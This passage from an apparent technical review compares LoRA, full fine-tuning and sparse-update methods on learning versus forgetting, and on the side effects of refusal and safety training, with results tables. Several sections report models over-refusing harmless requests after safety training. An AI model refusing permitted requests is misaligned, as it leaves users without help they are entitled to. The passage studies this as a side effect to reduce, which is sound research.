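More recent studies trace whole trade-off curves or vary the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, Liu and colleagues found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs than lower ones, the opposite of what we would expect if limiting rank were a good safeguard. They could also reproduce the pattern in which LoRA learns less and forgets less by keeping only the learning rate at which each method learned best. Their result holds for full fine-tuning with the optimiser that had trained the original model.

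Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found that this condition matters for Llama-2-7B in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*. They trained the model on 100,000 mathematics problems using either Adam, the optimiser family used to train the original model, or Muon, a newer optimiser. LoRA had rank 8, and each method used its own best learning rate. Retained ability is the average score on five common-sense and science tests, on which the original model scored 63.5%.

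| | Learned (GSM8K, %) | Retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, Muon | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 56.9 |

With Adam, LoRA learned 2.0 points less and retained 0.9 points more, which could be another position on the same curve. It retained more on four of the five tests and less on the other. With Muon, LoRA both learned and retained more. Low rank seems to have protected the model from Muon, which suited it badly.

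Qu and colleagues then varied the rank at a fixed learning rate. With Adam, forgetting rose steadily with rank. With Muon, it fell until the rank reached about 32 to 64, then rose, so the lowest rank did not cause the least forgetting. They suggest that an adapter with too little capacity disrupts more of what the model has already learned, although these runs did not control for how much the model learned during fine-tuning.

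Methods with the same rank limit can also differ in how much they learn and forget. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts its two thin matrices from the strongest singular directions of the original weights. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, PiSSA often retained less than LoRA at the same learning rate. In the same paper, DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, had higher average task scores than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons. This hints that LoRA's good retention comes with weaker task performance. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) improved LoRA's trade-off on Llama-3.1-8B by adding a penalty during training, so limiting rank alone does not prevent all avoidable forgetting.

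A model can forget less and still end up less accurate. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an early language model, on several classification tasks one after another. Over five runs, average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but average accuracy at the end was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%. The LoRA models were less accurate because they had learned much less in the first place.

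### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

LoRA doesn't always learn less than full fine-tuning, which makes it harder to dismiss most of its advantage as undertraining. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning data when it was applied to all the weight matrices, especially those in the feed-forward layers, and had enough capacity for the dataset. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement across a range of models.

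The choice of which matrices to adapt mattered even when the number of trained parameters was nearly equal. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on only the attention matrices, with 0.25 billion parameters, did worse than one on only the feed-forward matrices, with 0.24 billion. In some settings, large batches (many examples per training step) also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

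An adapter's capacity is how much information it can store. According to earlier work that the lab cites, a network can store roughly 2 bits per parameter. A language model needs roughly 1 bit per token to memorise text, but this is an upper limit, because it can learn useful patterns without memorising every word.

These figures explain some of the results of Biderman and colleagues. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters and could hold about 1.3 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens of code contain up to 20 billion bits, so LoRA did not have enough capacity. The mathematics instruction set contains only about 0.1 billion bits. A rank-64 adapter can hold three times that and came close to full fine-tuning, while a rank-16 adapter can hold slightly less than the set contains and did worse. The code instruction set does not fit this pattern, because it is smaller still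 but rank 64 did much worse than full fine-tuning.

LoRA keeps learning after it runs out of capacity. The lab found that low-rank adapters at first followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. After that, more training brought smaller gains.

LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, the lab estimated that LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times as high, and perhaps 15 times as high for short runs. The lab does not have a full explanation for the ratio. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends rates that differ by a factor of about 33, so a factor of ten is only a rough guide. In the settings that Biderman and colleagues list for code pretraining, both methods have the same rate, which probably held LoRA back there.

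### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

In the lab's reinforcement learning experiments, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The model wrote complete solutions to mathematics problems and received a reward for each correct answer. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it provides about 1 bit of information per solution, regardless of length, whereas supervised training provides information with every token.

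One of the experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from training. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number. By the same estimate, a low-rank adapter could also hold the information from the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

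This supports the first premise of the argument for the safeguard, that the intended change needs few directions, but weakens the third, that a tight limit forces the optimiser to use the available directions for the intended change. If rank 1, the lowest possible rank, has several times the capacity that the training signal can fill, it leaves room for other changes. The comparison is only suggestive, because bits of storage and directions in a matrix are different quantities.

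### What equal learning implies for forgetting

The lab measured loss and reward, not forgetting. Its explanation for equal learning has a consequence for side effects all the same. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of token i. A small training step of size η on token i then changes the log-probability of any other token j by about

η (gᵢ·gⱼ).

This change is learning if token j belongs to the target behaviour, and a side effect otherwise. The lab cites an argument that these products are about the same for LoRA as for full fine-tuning when the adapters cover all layers. If so, a small amount of training should have about the same side effects with either method.

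LoRA starts with B at zero and A at random values. Under plain gradient descent, the first LoRA update to the matrix W is therefore proportional to −G AᵀA, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The average of AᵀA over the random values of A is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the average LoRA update points in the same direction as the full fine-tuning update, −G. At low rank, individual updates still vary around that average.

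Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the link between gradients and forgetting. They sorted questions into those a model already answered correctly and those it got wrong, then trained it on the second group. With full fine-tuning on a broad knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 168 new answers and forgot 188 old ones. The forgotten questions were mostly those whose gradients most strongly opposed the gradients of the training questions. Among the questions with opposing gradients, Qwen2.5-3B forgot 118 in the most strongly opposed third and none in the least opposed third. They observed similar forgetting with LoRA.

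The approximation holds only for small changes. As B and A grow, the two methods take different paths, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found that they can forget different amounts even at equal accuracy. LoRA usually forgot less, but not always. For short alignment runs, the approximation suggests that low rank alone may offer little protection.

### A model that lost its thinking mode

Another case looks much more favourable to LoRA. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3-14B at mathematics. In its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, the original model scored 45.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. After full fine-tuning it scored 22.2%, although it had improved on the training problems. After a LoRA run it scored 46.7%.

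Random variation in the evaluation does not explain the drop. Each figure is an average of three or four evaluations, and a single model's scores typically varied by about 3 or 4 points between evaluations.

The two runs differed in more than rank, however. Verma measured full fine-tuning after 200 steps and LoRA after 100, so the two models may not have learned the same amount. The LoRA run kept its original weights in a compressed 4-bit format, while full fine-tuning used 16-bit numbers throughout. LoRA also left the embeddings (which turn words into numbers) and the output layer (which turns numbers back into words) frozen, whereas full fine-tuning changed both.

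Verma believes these frozen layers protected the thinking mode. If so, the protection came from which layers LoRA could change, not from the low rank of its updates, and full fine-tuning with the same layers frozen might have done equally well. Verma did not test this. The book also reports that full fine-tuning moved the weights about seven times as far as LoRA did, but that figure compares the full run on a 14-billion-parameter model with a LoRA run on a 32-billion-parameter model.

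In another run, a 14-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, which uses a teacher model's outputs instead of a reward, scored 47.5% after 200 steps. This makes it less likely that 200 steps of training were enough to cause the damage. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well on AIME after reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B-Base. That model had no thinking mode to lose, because Qwen3 gains it in later training.

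### Ability is not conduct

Nearly all of these experiments measure ability rather than conduct. Verma's result comes closest to measuring conduct, since the model may have lost a way of working as well as a skill. Biderman and colleagues also measured the variety of a model's answers by generating 50 solutions to each programming problem and counting the different ones. Full fine-tuning produced the fewest, the original model the most, and LoRA fell in between. They call this a coarse measure, because two solutions can count as different when only their formatting differs.

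*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on judging whether prompts are safe. Although the task concerns safety, the comparison measures how well a model learns it, so it doesn't show what else changes in the model's behaviour.

The usual tests of forgetting would miss many changes in behaviour. The multiple-choice tests that Biderman and colleagues used are scored only on the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Since the model does not have to write a reply, it could start refusing harmless requests or flattering its users without lowering its score. In the refusal training by Yu and colleagues, for example, plain LoRA did little harm to performance in mathematics but greatly increased over-refusal.

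## Sparse updates: imposed and observed

Developers can impose sparsity on an update by freezing most weights before training, usually with a mask. They can also let every weight change and observe afterwards that most did not. Only imposed sparsity is a safeguard developers can choose, but much of the interest in sparse updates comes from observed sparsity, which is common after reinforcement learning.

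Small training steps tend to produce both sparse updates and small side effects, so observed sparsity doesn't seem to be what keeps the side effects small. Imposed sparsity can reduce forgetting, but the best evidence for this comes from training carefully chosen weights to teach models facts rather than to change their behaviour.

### What reinforcement learning leaves unchanged

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models before and after reinforcement learning. They covered seven algorithms, counting preference methods such as direct preference optimisation as reinforcement learning. In their main comparison, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged (moved by no more than 0.00001), while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Every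 weight was trainable in all the reinforcement learning runs. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged even after about 8,000 steps.

The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. The exception was layer normalisation (small sets of weights that rescale the signal between layers), which hardly changed. In the four models where the researchers measured the rank of the updates, it averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible, so these updates were sparse but not low-rank. But this measure counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so a few directions could still account for most of the change.

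Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Even when the seed, data and algorithm all differed, another method also changed 59% of the weights that preference training changed, compared with 23% expected by chance.

### Training only the weights that changed

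Mukherjee and colleagues then imposed the sparsity they had observed. They trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, then trained the original model again with all the other weights frozen. They did this with direct preference optimisation and PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps.

The masked models did at least as well as the normal ones. With preference training, the masked model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning tests, against 40.3% for the normal model. With PRIME, the masked model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, against 69.8%. The masked and normal models had the same values for 94.0% of their weights with preference training and 90.5% with PRIME. Much of this agreement is expected, because the original model would already agree with a normally trained one on roughly 80% of weights, judging by the released models.

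This experiment supports the idea that the intended change requires updating only some of the weights, but it gives no reason to expect fewer side effects. If the masked model is almost identical to the normal one, its side effects should be almost identical too. A developer would also have to complete a full training run to find the mask.

### Data or algorithm?

Mukherjee and colleagues suspected that sparsity came mainly from the data, not the algorithm, since reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own output, while supervised fine-tuning usually uses text from elsewhere. Their comparison includes supervised training on the model's own correct answers and preference training on data unlike its output.

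| Model | Training | Data close to the model's own output | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised, on its own correct answers | Yes | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same, repeated in rounds | Yes | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | Yes | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | No | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | No | 6.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | Preference | No | 7.7 |

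Across all rows, the sparsity of the update varies with the training data. This is plausible because a model needs little adjustment to produce text it was already likely to produce. Removing the usual penalty on drift from the original model barely changed the sparsity, leaving 68.8% of weights unchanged instead of 69.8%.

The table is not a controlled experiment, though. Some rows come from models that other teams released, and those teams may have used different learning rates and numbers of steps. A larger learning rate moves weights further, regardless of the training data.

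*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) has the same difficulty. It compared supervised training on fixed data with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores text that the student model generates. Distillation left 83% of the weights unchanged, compared with 27% for supervised training, and the ordering held at every threshold the paper tested. However, the supervised update was about 17 times as large relative to the original weights, and the same cause may have made it both larger and denser.

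### What counts as unchanged

The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on how large a change the researcher ignores. Mukherjee and colleagues report this share at several thresholds in an appendix. The smallest threshold, 10⁻⁸, is close to requiring an exact match.

| Released model | Algorithm | Unchanged at 0.00000001 (%) | Unchanged at 0.00001 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GRPO | 68.1 | 68.5 |
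| Tülu-3-8B | Direct preference optimisation | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | PPO | 52.5 | 80.8 |
| Eurus-7B | KTO | 71.8 | 96.0 |

In the Eurus update, 28% of weights count as changed at the stricter threshold, instead of 4%. A fixed threshold also treats large and small weights differently. For example, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged at a threshold of 0.00001.

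In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same. By this test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19%. In a pair of models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base to similar performance in mathematics, reinforcement learning left 68.3% of weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning left 18.8%. The difference is therefore real, but its size varies widely between models.

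Weights can match exactly despite a small change, because the models store them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its stored value, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical step in their runs moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value of a weight that size changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

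Training software usually keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps add up. Over the 400 steps of one of these runs, a weight that always moved in the same direction would move about 0.0012 in total and show a clear change. If each step's direction were random, the weight would typically move only about 0.00006, and a weight of 0.02 would probably keep its stored value.

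Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of stored weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although about 99% had a nonzero gradient. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that only 1.27% of the weights that moved in a step showed any change in bfloat16. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), sparsity was weak in a 32-bit format and strongest in an 8-bit one. These figures are for single steps or short intervals, so they show higher sparsity than figures for whole training runs.

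The most direct test changes only the number format. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in 32-bit numbers and obtained models with identical performance but no sparsity in their weight updates. So the benefits of reinforcement learning for these models did not depend on leaving any weights exactly unchanged.

Rounding cannot fully explain the sparsity, because developers also store supervised models in bfloat16, and almost all of those models' weights change. The weights must also move less in total during reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which suggests that step size is a large part of the reason.

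### A diffuse field of tiny shifts

Verma measured the same thing with a much coarser threshold, counting a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. No weight in either of two mathematics runs crossed this threshold, and Verma concludes that reinforcement learning makes a "diffuse field of tiny shifts" with no distinct subnetwork.

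This does not contradict the earlier finding as directly as it seems to. For a matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, Verma's cut-off is 0.0002, which is 20 times the threshold that Mukherjee and colleagues used. If a fifth of the weights had moved by 0.00005 and the rest not at all, Verma's test would still detect no change. The result shows that no weight moved far, but not that the movement was spread evenly.

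One of the two runs was the full fine-tuning run that damaged Qwen3-14B's thinking mode as a side effect, even though its update was perfectly sparse by Verma's threshold.

### Where the visible changes fall

Zhu and colleagues also compared which weights reinforcement learning changed in five models. Different teams had trained these models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter original, using different data and algorithms. The changed weights formed stripes along certain rows and columns, and the stripes were largely the same in all five.

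The changes tended to fall outside the principal weights, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix. They fell on weights close to zero more often than expected by chance. Rounding helps explain the second pattern, because a single step of 0.000003 can change a weight of 0.0005 but is far too small to change one of 0.02.

The structure of the original weights, as well as rounding, helps determine which weights training visibly changes. The researchers rotated some of Qwen3-4B-Base's matrices without changing the model's outputs, then trained it again. In the rotated layers, the overlap between the weights that changed in this run and those that changed in the earlier run fell to chance. In the other layers, it stayed high.

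They then imposed masks based on this pattern. When training could change only the weights that were non-principal or close to zero, about 70% of the total, the model reached roughly the same accuracy as in normal training and drifted from the original model at about the same rate. A mask that allowed only principal weights to change slowed learning and gave much worse results. A developer can thus freeze some weights with little loss of accuracy, but the mask that achieved this did not noticeably reduce drift. The accuracy tests were all in mathematics, so they did not measure whether other behaviour changed less.

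### Step size as a common cause

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve earlier abilities better because it updates fewer weights. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran a controlled experiment that can test this explanation. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to imitate larger teacher models on medicine, science and arithmetic. The training text came from either the student or the teacher, and the learning rate was either 0.00001 or 0.00005. The other optimiser settings stayed the same, and all weights could change.

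The learning rate affected sparsity and performance on unrelated tests far more than the source of the text did. At the lower rate, 85% to 90% of the weights were unchanged, and average performance on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, only 52% to 60% were unchanged, and average performance fell by 11 to 14 points. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's text produced updates at least as sparse as training on the student's.

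With one of the two training objectives, accuracy on the target tasks stayed between 71% and 73% at both learning rates, so the extra forgetting at the higher rate did not come with better performance on those tasks. The lower rate avoided most of the forgetting without a mask or rank limit.

This also weakens the explanation from data, though perhaps not for all kinds of data. Each teacher came from the same model family as its student, so its text may have been closer to the student's own than ordinary human writing is. Alignment datasets written by people or unrelated models could still need larger changes.

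Sparsity and low forgetting occurred together in these experiments, but a lower learning rate produced both. The lower rate could still have reduced forgetting by leaving more weights unchanged. The 32-bit runs by Shenfeld and colleagues make that unlikely, because small changes to every weight performed as well as larger changes to a few. This inference assumes that their finding of identical performance covers old tasks as well as the new one.

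### Sparse memory fine-tuning

The strongest result for imposed sparsity comes from *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, which replaces one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the layer runs four separate searches of the table, retrieves 32 slots in each, and combines their contents. Training changes only the slots that matter most for the current batch and freezes the rest of the model.

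The method chooses slots with a score borrowed from document search:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σ c(j)] × log[(1000 + 1) / (b(i) + 1)].

c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i on the current batch, and b(i) is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, on which it reads that slot. If the model reads a slot on all 1,000 batches, the logarithm is log(1001/1001) = 0, so the slot scores zero however often the model reads it on the current batch. If it reads the slot on none of them, the logarithm is about 6.9. The score is therefore higher for slots that are specific to the new material.

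The researchers taught models 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then measured how well the models still answered an unrelated set of questions. The score on these questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which trained 500 slots at each step. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. It also gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting when the researchers varied the settings of all three.

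The methods in the main comparison differ in more than sparsity. Sparse memory fine-tuning needed a different architecture and used plain gradient descent, while the other two methods used AdamW. It still caused less forgetting when all three used AdamW. Full fine-tuning of the same memory model caused severe forgetting, so the architecture alone did not prevent it.

Another test held the architecture and the number of trainable slots constant. When the researchers chose slots by how often the batch read them, without discounting slots that were also used heavily in general, the model learned about as much but forgot more. The gap grew when they trained only 50 slots at a time. Since both selection methods gave the same sparsity, the difference came from which slots they trained.

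The limit also applies to each step rather than the whole run, so the final update may be much less sparse than any single step. For example, training 500 slots for each of 1,000 facts could change up to 500,000 slots, half the table. Storing new facts in slots that other text rarely uses seems to be what protects old knowledge.

Follow-up work has added memory layers to models that originally lacked them. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports that sparse memory fine-tuning learned quickly with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Because full fine-tuning did poorly at both learning and retention, its settings may have been unsuitable.

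Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, found a less one-sided result with Qwen-2.5-0.5B. The sparse method raised accuracy on medical exam questions by 2.5 points and kept two measures of forgetting within about a point of the original model's scores. LoRA and full fine-tuning caused more forgetting but also raised accuracy more. Because the methods were not compared at equal accuracy gains, the sparse method's lower forgetting could reflect a better trade-off or just less training.

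### Masks in safety training

Facts are an easy case for this approach, because a fact about one swimmer or one television series has little to do with most other text. Refusal has to work across many subjects, and the requests that should trigger it resemble harmless ones, so masking may not isolate weights that affect only the intended behaviour.

The refusal experiment by Yu and colleagues, described earlier, helps separate the effect of how many neurons are trained from the effect of which ones, because its refusal mask and random mask left the same number trainable. The refusal mask reduced harmful answers about twice as much as the random mask, and over-refusal stayed low with both.

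Choosing the right neurons clearly helped the model learn to refuse. Whether that choice also prevented over-refusal is less clear, because over-refusal stayed low with the random mask too, and both masks weakened the training. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train with the random mask until the model blocked as many harmful requests as it did with the refusal mask, and stop plain LoRA training early at the same level of blocking. If over-refusal then stayed low with both masks but not with LoRA, the cause would be sparsity itself, and if it stayed low only with the refusal mask, the cause would be the choice of neurons.

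## Safety training with low-rank updates

The case for low-rank updates should be strongest in refusal training, because a change in very few directions is enough to make a model refuse. In several experiments, LoRA at ranks from 1 to 16 taught refusal about as well as full fine-tuning and usually preserved far more skill in mathematics, science or coding. However, models trained at low rank still over-refused, turning down many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

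A geometry problem probably has little in common with harmful requests, so an update that teaches a model to refuse them barely affects its answer. The earlier question about killing a computer process resembles those requests more, and limiting the update's rank does not reduce the resemblance.

### Refusal training of reasoning models

Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, who named the safety tax in 2025, measured it after full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman followed their set-up and added LoRA for comparison. They started with three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs: two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, each preceded by the thought "I should not answer this question!"

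The researchers trained rank-1 LoRA updates on only the feed-forward matrices for 10 epochs, and ran full fine-tuning for 5. They tested a checkpoint after every epoch. They measured safety with 310 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT and a second set of requests, BeaverTails, that spans 14 categories of harm. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe. They measured ability with the AIME mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming problems.

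All three models became about as safe with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, and LoRA kept them close to their original ability, while full fine-tuning reduced it. However, with LoRA the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little coding skill and the Llama model did slightly worse on AIME. The tests did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

Testing every checkpoint guards against making full fine-tuning look worse only because it trained for longer. But the earliest checkpoint came after a full epoch, and full fine-tuning might have reached the same safety with less damage if training had stopped earlier. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ten training examples made reasoning models almost as safe as 1,000 did, and sometimes safer.

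The learning rate probably favoured LoRA too. Both methods used a rate of 0.00005, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. Piskorz and colleagues also saw heavy forgetting at this rate in a small Llama model. Some of the safety tax in the comparison may therefore come from large training steps.

### Which matrices and layers matter

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the adapter on the 14-billion-parameter model and found that rank 1 was best or close to best. However, they list a single value of α, 16, for all their runs. If α stayed fixed as the rank changed, the multiplier α/r was 16 at rank 1 and 2 at rank 8, so the comparison varied the strength of the update as well as its rank.

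Adapting the attention matrices in addition to the feed-forward ones made little difference. Each feed-forward block in this model has three matrices, the gate, up and down projections. Adapting only the up projection worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on the coding tests. Adapting only the gate or only the down projection worked less well.

The choice of layers also mattered. The model has 48 layers, and the researchers adapted the up projection in 16 of them at a time. Adapting layers 17 to 32 worked as well as adapting the whole network on AIME and GPQA, and only slightly worse on coding. Adapting layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 gave clearly worse trade-offs.

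Sixteen rank-1 updates therefore nearly matched the best result. This strongly supports the first premise, that the intended change needs few directions, at least when that change is refusing openly harmful requests. It also shows that performance depends heavily on factors other than rank, since all these adapters had rank 1 and some did much better than others.

### How surplus rank erases an old task

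The theorem that bounds LoRA's damage to an old task, introduced earlier, rests on a simplified model in which each task's inputs combine a strong signal with faint noise. If s is the strength of the signal, n the strength of the noise, Θ the correct weight matrix and P the projection onto the signal directions, the loss of a weight matrix W is

s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + n²‖(I − P)W‖².

The first term is the error on the signal, and the second is the model's response to noise. C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

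The old task's directions carry only noise in the new task's data, so any weights along them add to the second term. Full fine-tuning therefore eventually erases those weights.

A rank-r LoRA update has only r directions. Let a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … be the singular values of the new task's solution and b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … those of the old one. Learning the new task's i-th direction lowers the loss by s²aᵢ², and erasing the old task's i-th direction lowers it by n²bᵢ². The theorem assumes the noise is small enough that learning any of the r₀ directions the new task needs lowers the loss more than erasing any of the old task's directions. LoRA therefore uses its first r₀ directions to learn the new task and the remaining r − r₀ to erase the old task's strongest directions.

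Erasing any one direction harms the old task at most as much as erasing the task's strongest direction would. Apart from the noise term, this gives the earlier bound, C × (r − r₀) / (stable rank of the old solution).

Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated old tasks with stable ranks of 118.5, 15.5 and 1.2. Suppose the new task needs one direction and the developer chooses rank 8, which leaves seven extra directions. The bound is 7/118.5, or about 6% of C, for the first old task and 7/15.5, or about 45%, for the second. For the third it is 7/1.2, or almost six times C, which is too loose to guarantee anything. In the simulations, a wide range of ranks worked for the first task, a narrow range for the second and none for the third.

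In this model, the damage is also at least C × (r − r₀) divided by the ordinary rank of the old solution, so surplus rank always does some damage.

Setting the rank too low limits how well the model can learn the new task. With an update of rank r, the new-task loss is at least C × (1 − r/s), where s is the stable rank of the new solution. If s were 4, a rank-1 update would leave a loss of at least 75% of C.

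### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares the two methods after training has converged. Developers rarely train that long, and stopping early changes the result. In full fine-tuning with step size η, each step multiplies the remaining error in the new task's directions by 1 − 2ηs², and the weights in the old task's directions by 1 − 2ηn².

With a signal strength of 1 for both tasks, a noise strength of 0.1 and a step size of 0.25, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.995. After 10 steps, the new-task loss is below 1% of C, and erasure has raised the old-task loss by only about 0.2% of C. After 1,000 steps, that increase reaches about 99% of C. Full fine-tuning that stops at step 10 therefore does far less damage than the 6% that the bound allows for fully trained rank-8 LoRA. The theorem explains why LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning that runs too long, but it does not show that LoRA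 is safer than full fine-tuning that stops early enough.

The other important assumption is that the two tasks use separate input directions. This may be roughly true for refusal and competition mathematics, but it is much less plausible for refusal and harmless questions about weapons or drugs.

LoRA's failure on the instruction-tuned model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct fits the theorem only loosely. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions has a lower stable rank than reasoning, but they did not measure either one. The model was also less than a quarter of the size of the others, which could explain the failure just as well.

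### Refusal training of instruction-tuned models

LoRA worked much better on larger instruction-tuned models. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. It compared full fine-tuning, with and without 12,000 general examples mixed in, to LoRA on the safety data alone. The learning rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA, which is fairer than using the same rate for both.

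The table shows the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, followed by percentage accuracy on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (programming).

| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | MATH-500 | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 40.05 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 80.9 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.05 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 79.7 |
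| | Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 61.4 | 68.8 | 79.9 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 18.30 | 45.8 | 54.5 | 68.6 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.05 | 32.6 | 9.3 | 66.3 |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 42.0 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 45.6 | 53.5 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Before | 56.70 | 10.0 | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.00 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 39.0 |
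| | Full, mixed data | 29.35 | 14.4 | 55.5 | 39.9 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.15 | 12.6 | 53.4 | 40.2 |

On Qwen, full fine-tuning on safety data stopped almost every attack but lowered the mathematics score by 10.8 points. LoRA lowered it by 1.0 point but stopped fewer attacks. The Llama results are easier to compare because both methods stopped nearly all attacks. Full fine-tuning lowered Llama's mathematics score by 13.2 points, and LoRA lowered it by 0.2.

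Even with general data mixed in, full fine-tuning still left Qwen less safe than the LoRA model and 8.8 points worse at mathematics. LoRA did less well on Mistral, where it lowered the MMLU score by 3.4 points and the conversation quality score from 6.55 to 6.20 out of 10. Full fine-tuning on safety data lowered Mistral's conversation score much more, to 3.08.

LoRA was much less effective with preference training, which used pairs of safe and unsafe answers. On Mistral, it cut the attack success rate from 56.7% to 40.0%, while full fine-tuning cut it to 0.05%. Full fine-tuning also did better on the other two models, but by a smaller margin. LoRA preserved ability well in these runs, but it also taught less of the target behaviour.

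Two of the Qwen preference training runs produced models that were about equally safe on WildJailbreak. Attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time against the LoRA model and 30.0% of the time against the model fully fine-tuned on mixed data. The LoRA model scored 2.4 points higher on mathematics, but 0.3 points lower on MMLU and 1.0 point lower on programming. It was also less safe on another set of jailbreaks, where 15.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 10.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. LoRA therefore had no clear overall advantage in preference training at similar WildJailbreak safety.

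The effect of rank also differed from the theorem's prediction. Mou and colleagues found that a very low rank tended to reduce ability more, and a very high rank made the model less safe. Rank 16 worked best for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They too list a single α of 16, so a higher rank may simply have meant a weaker update.

### Larger updates with fewer side effects

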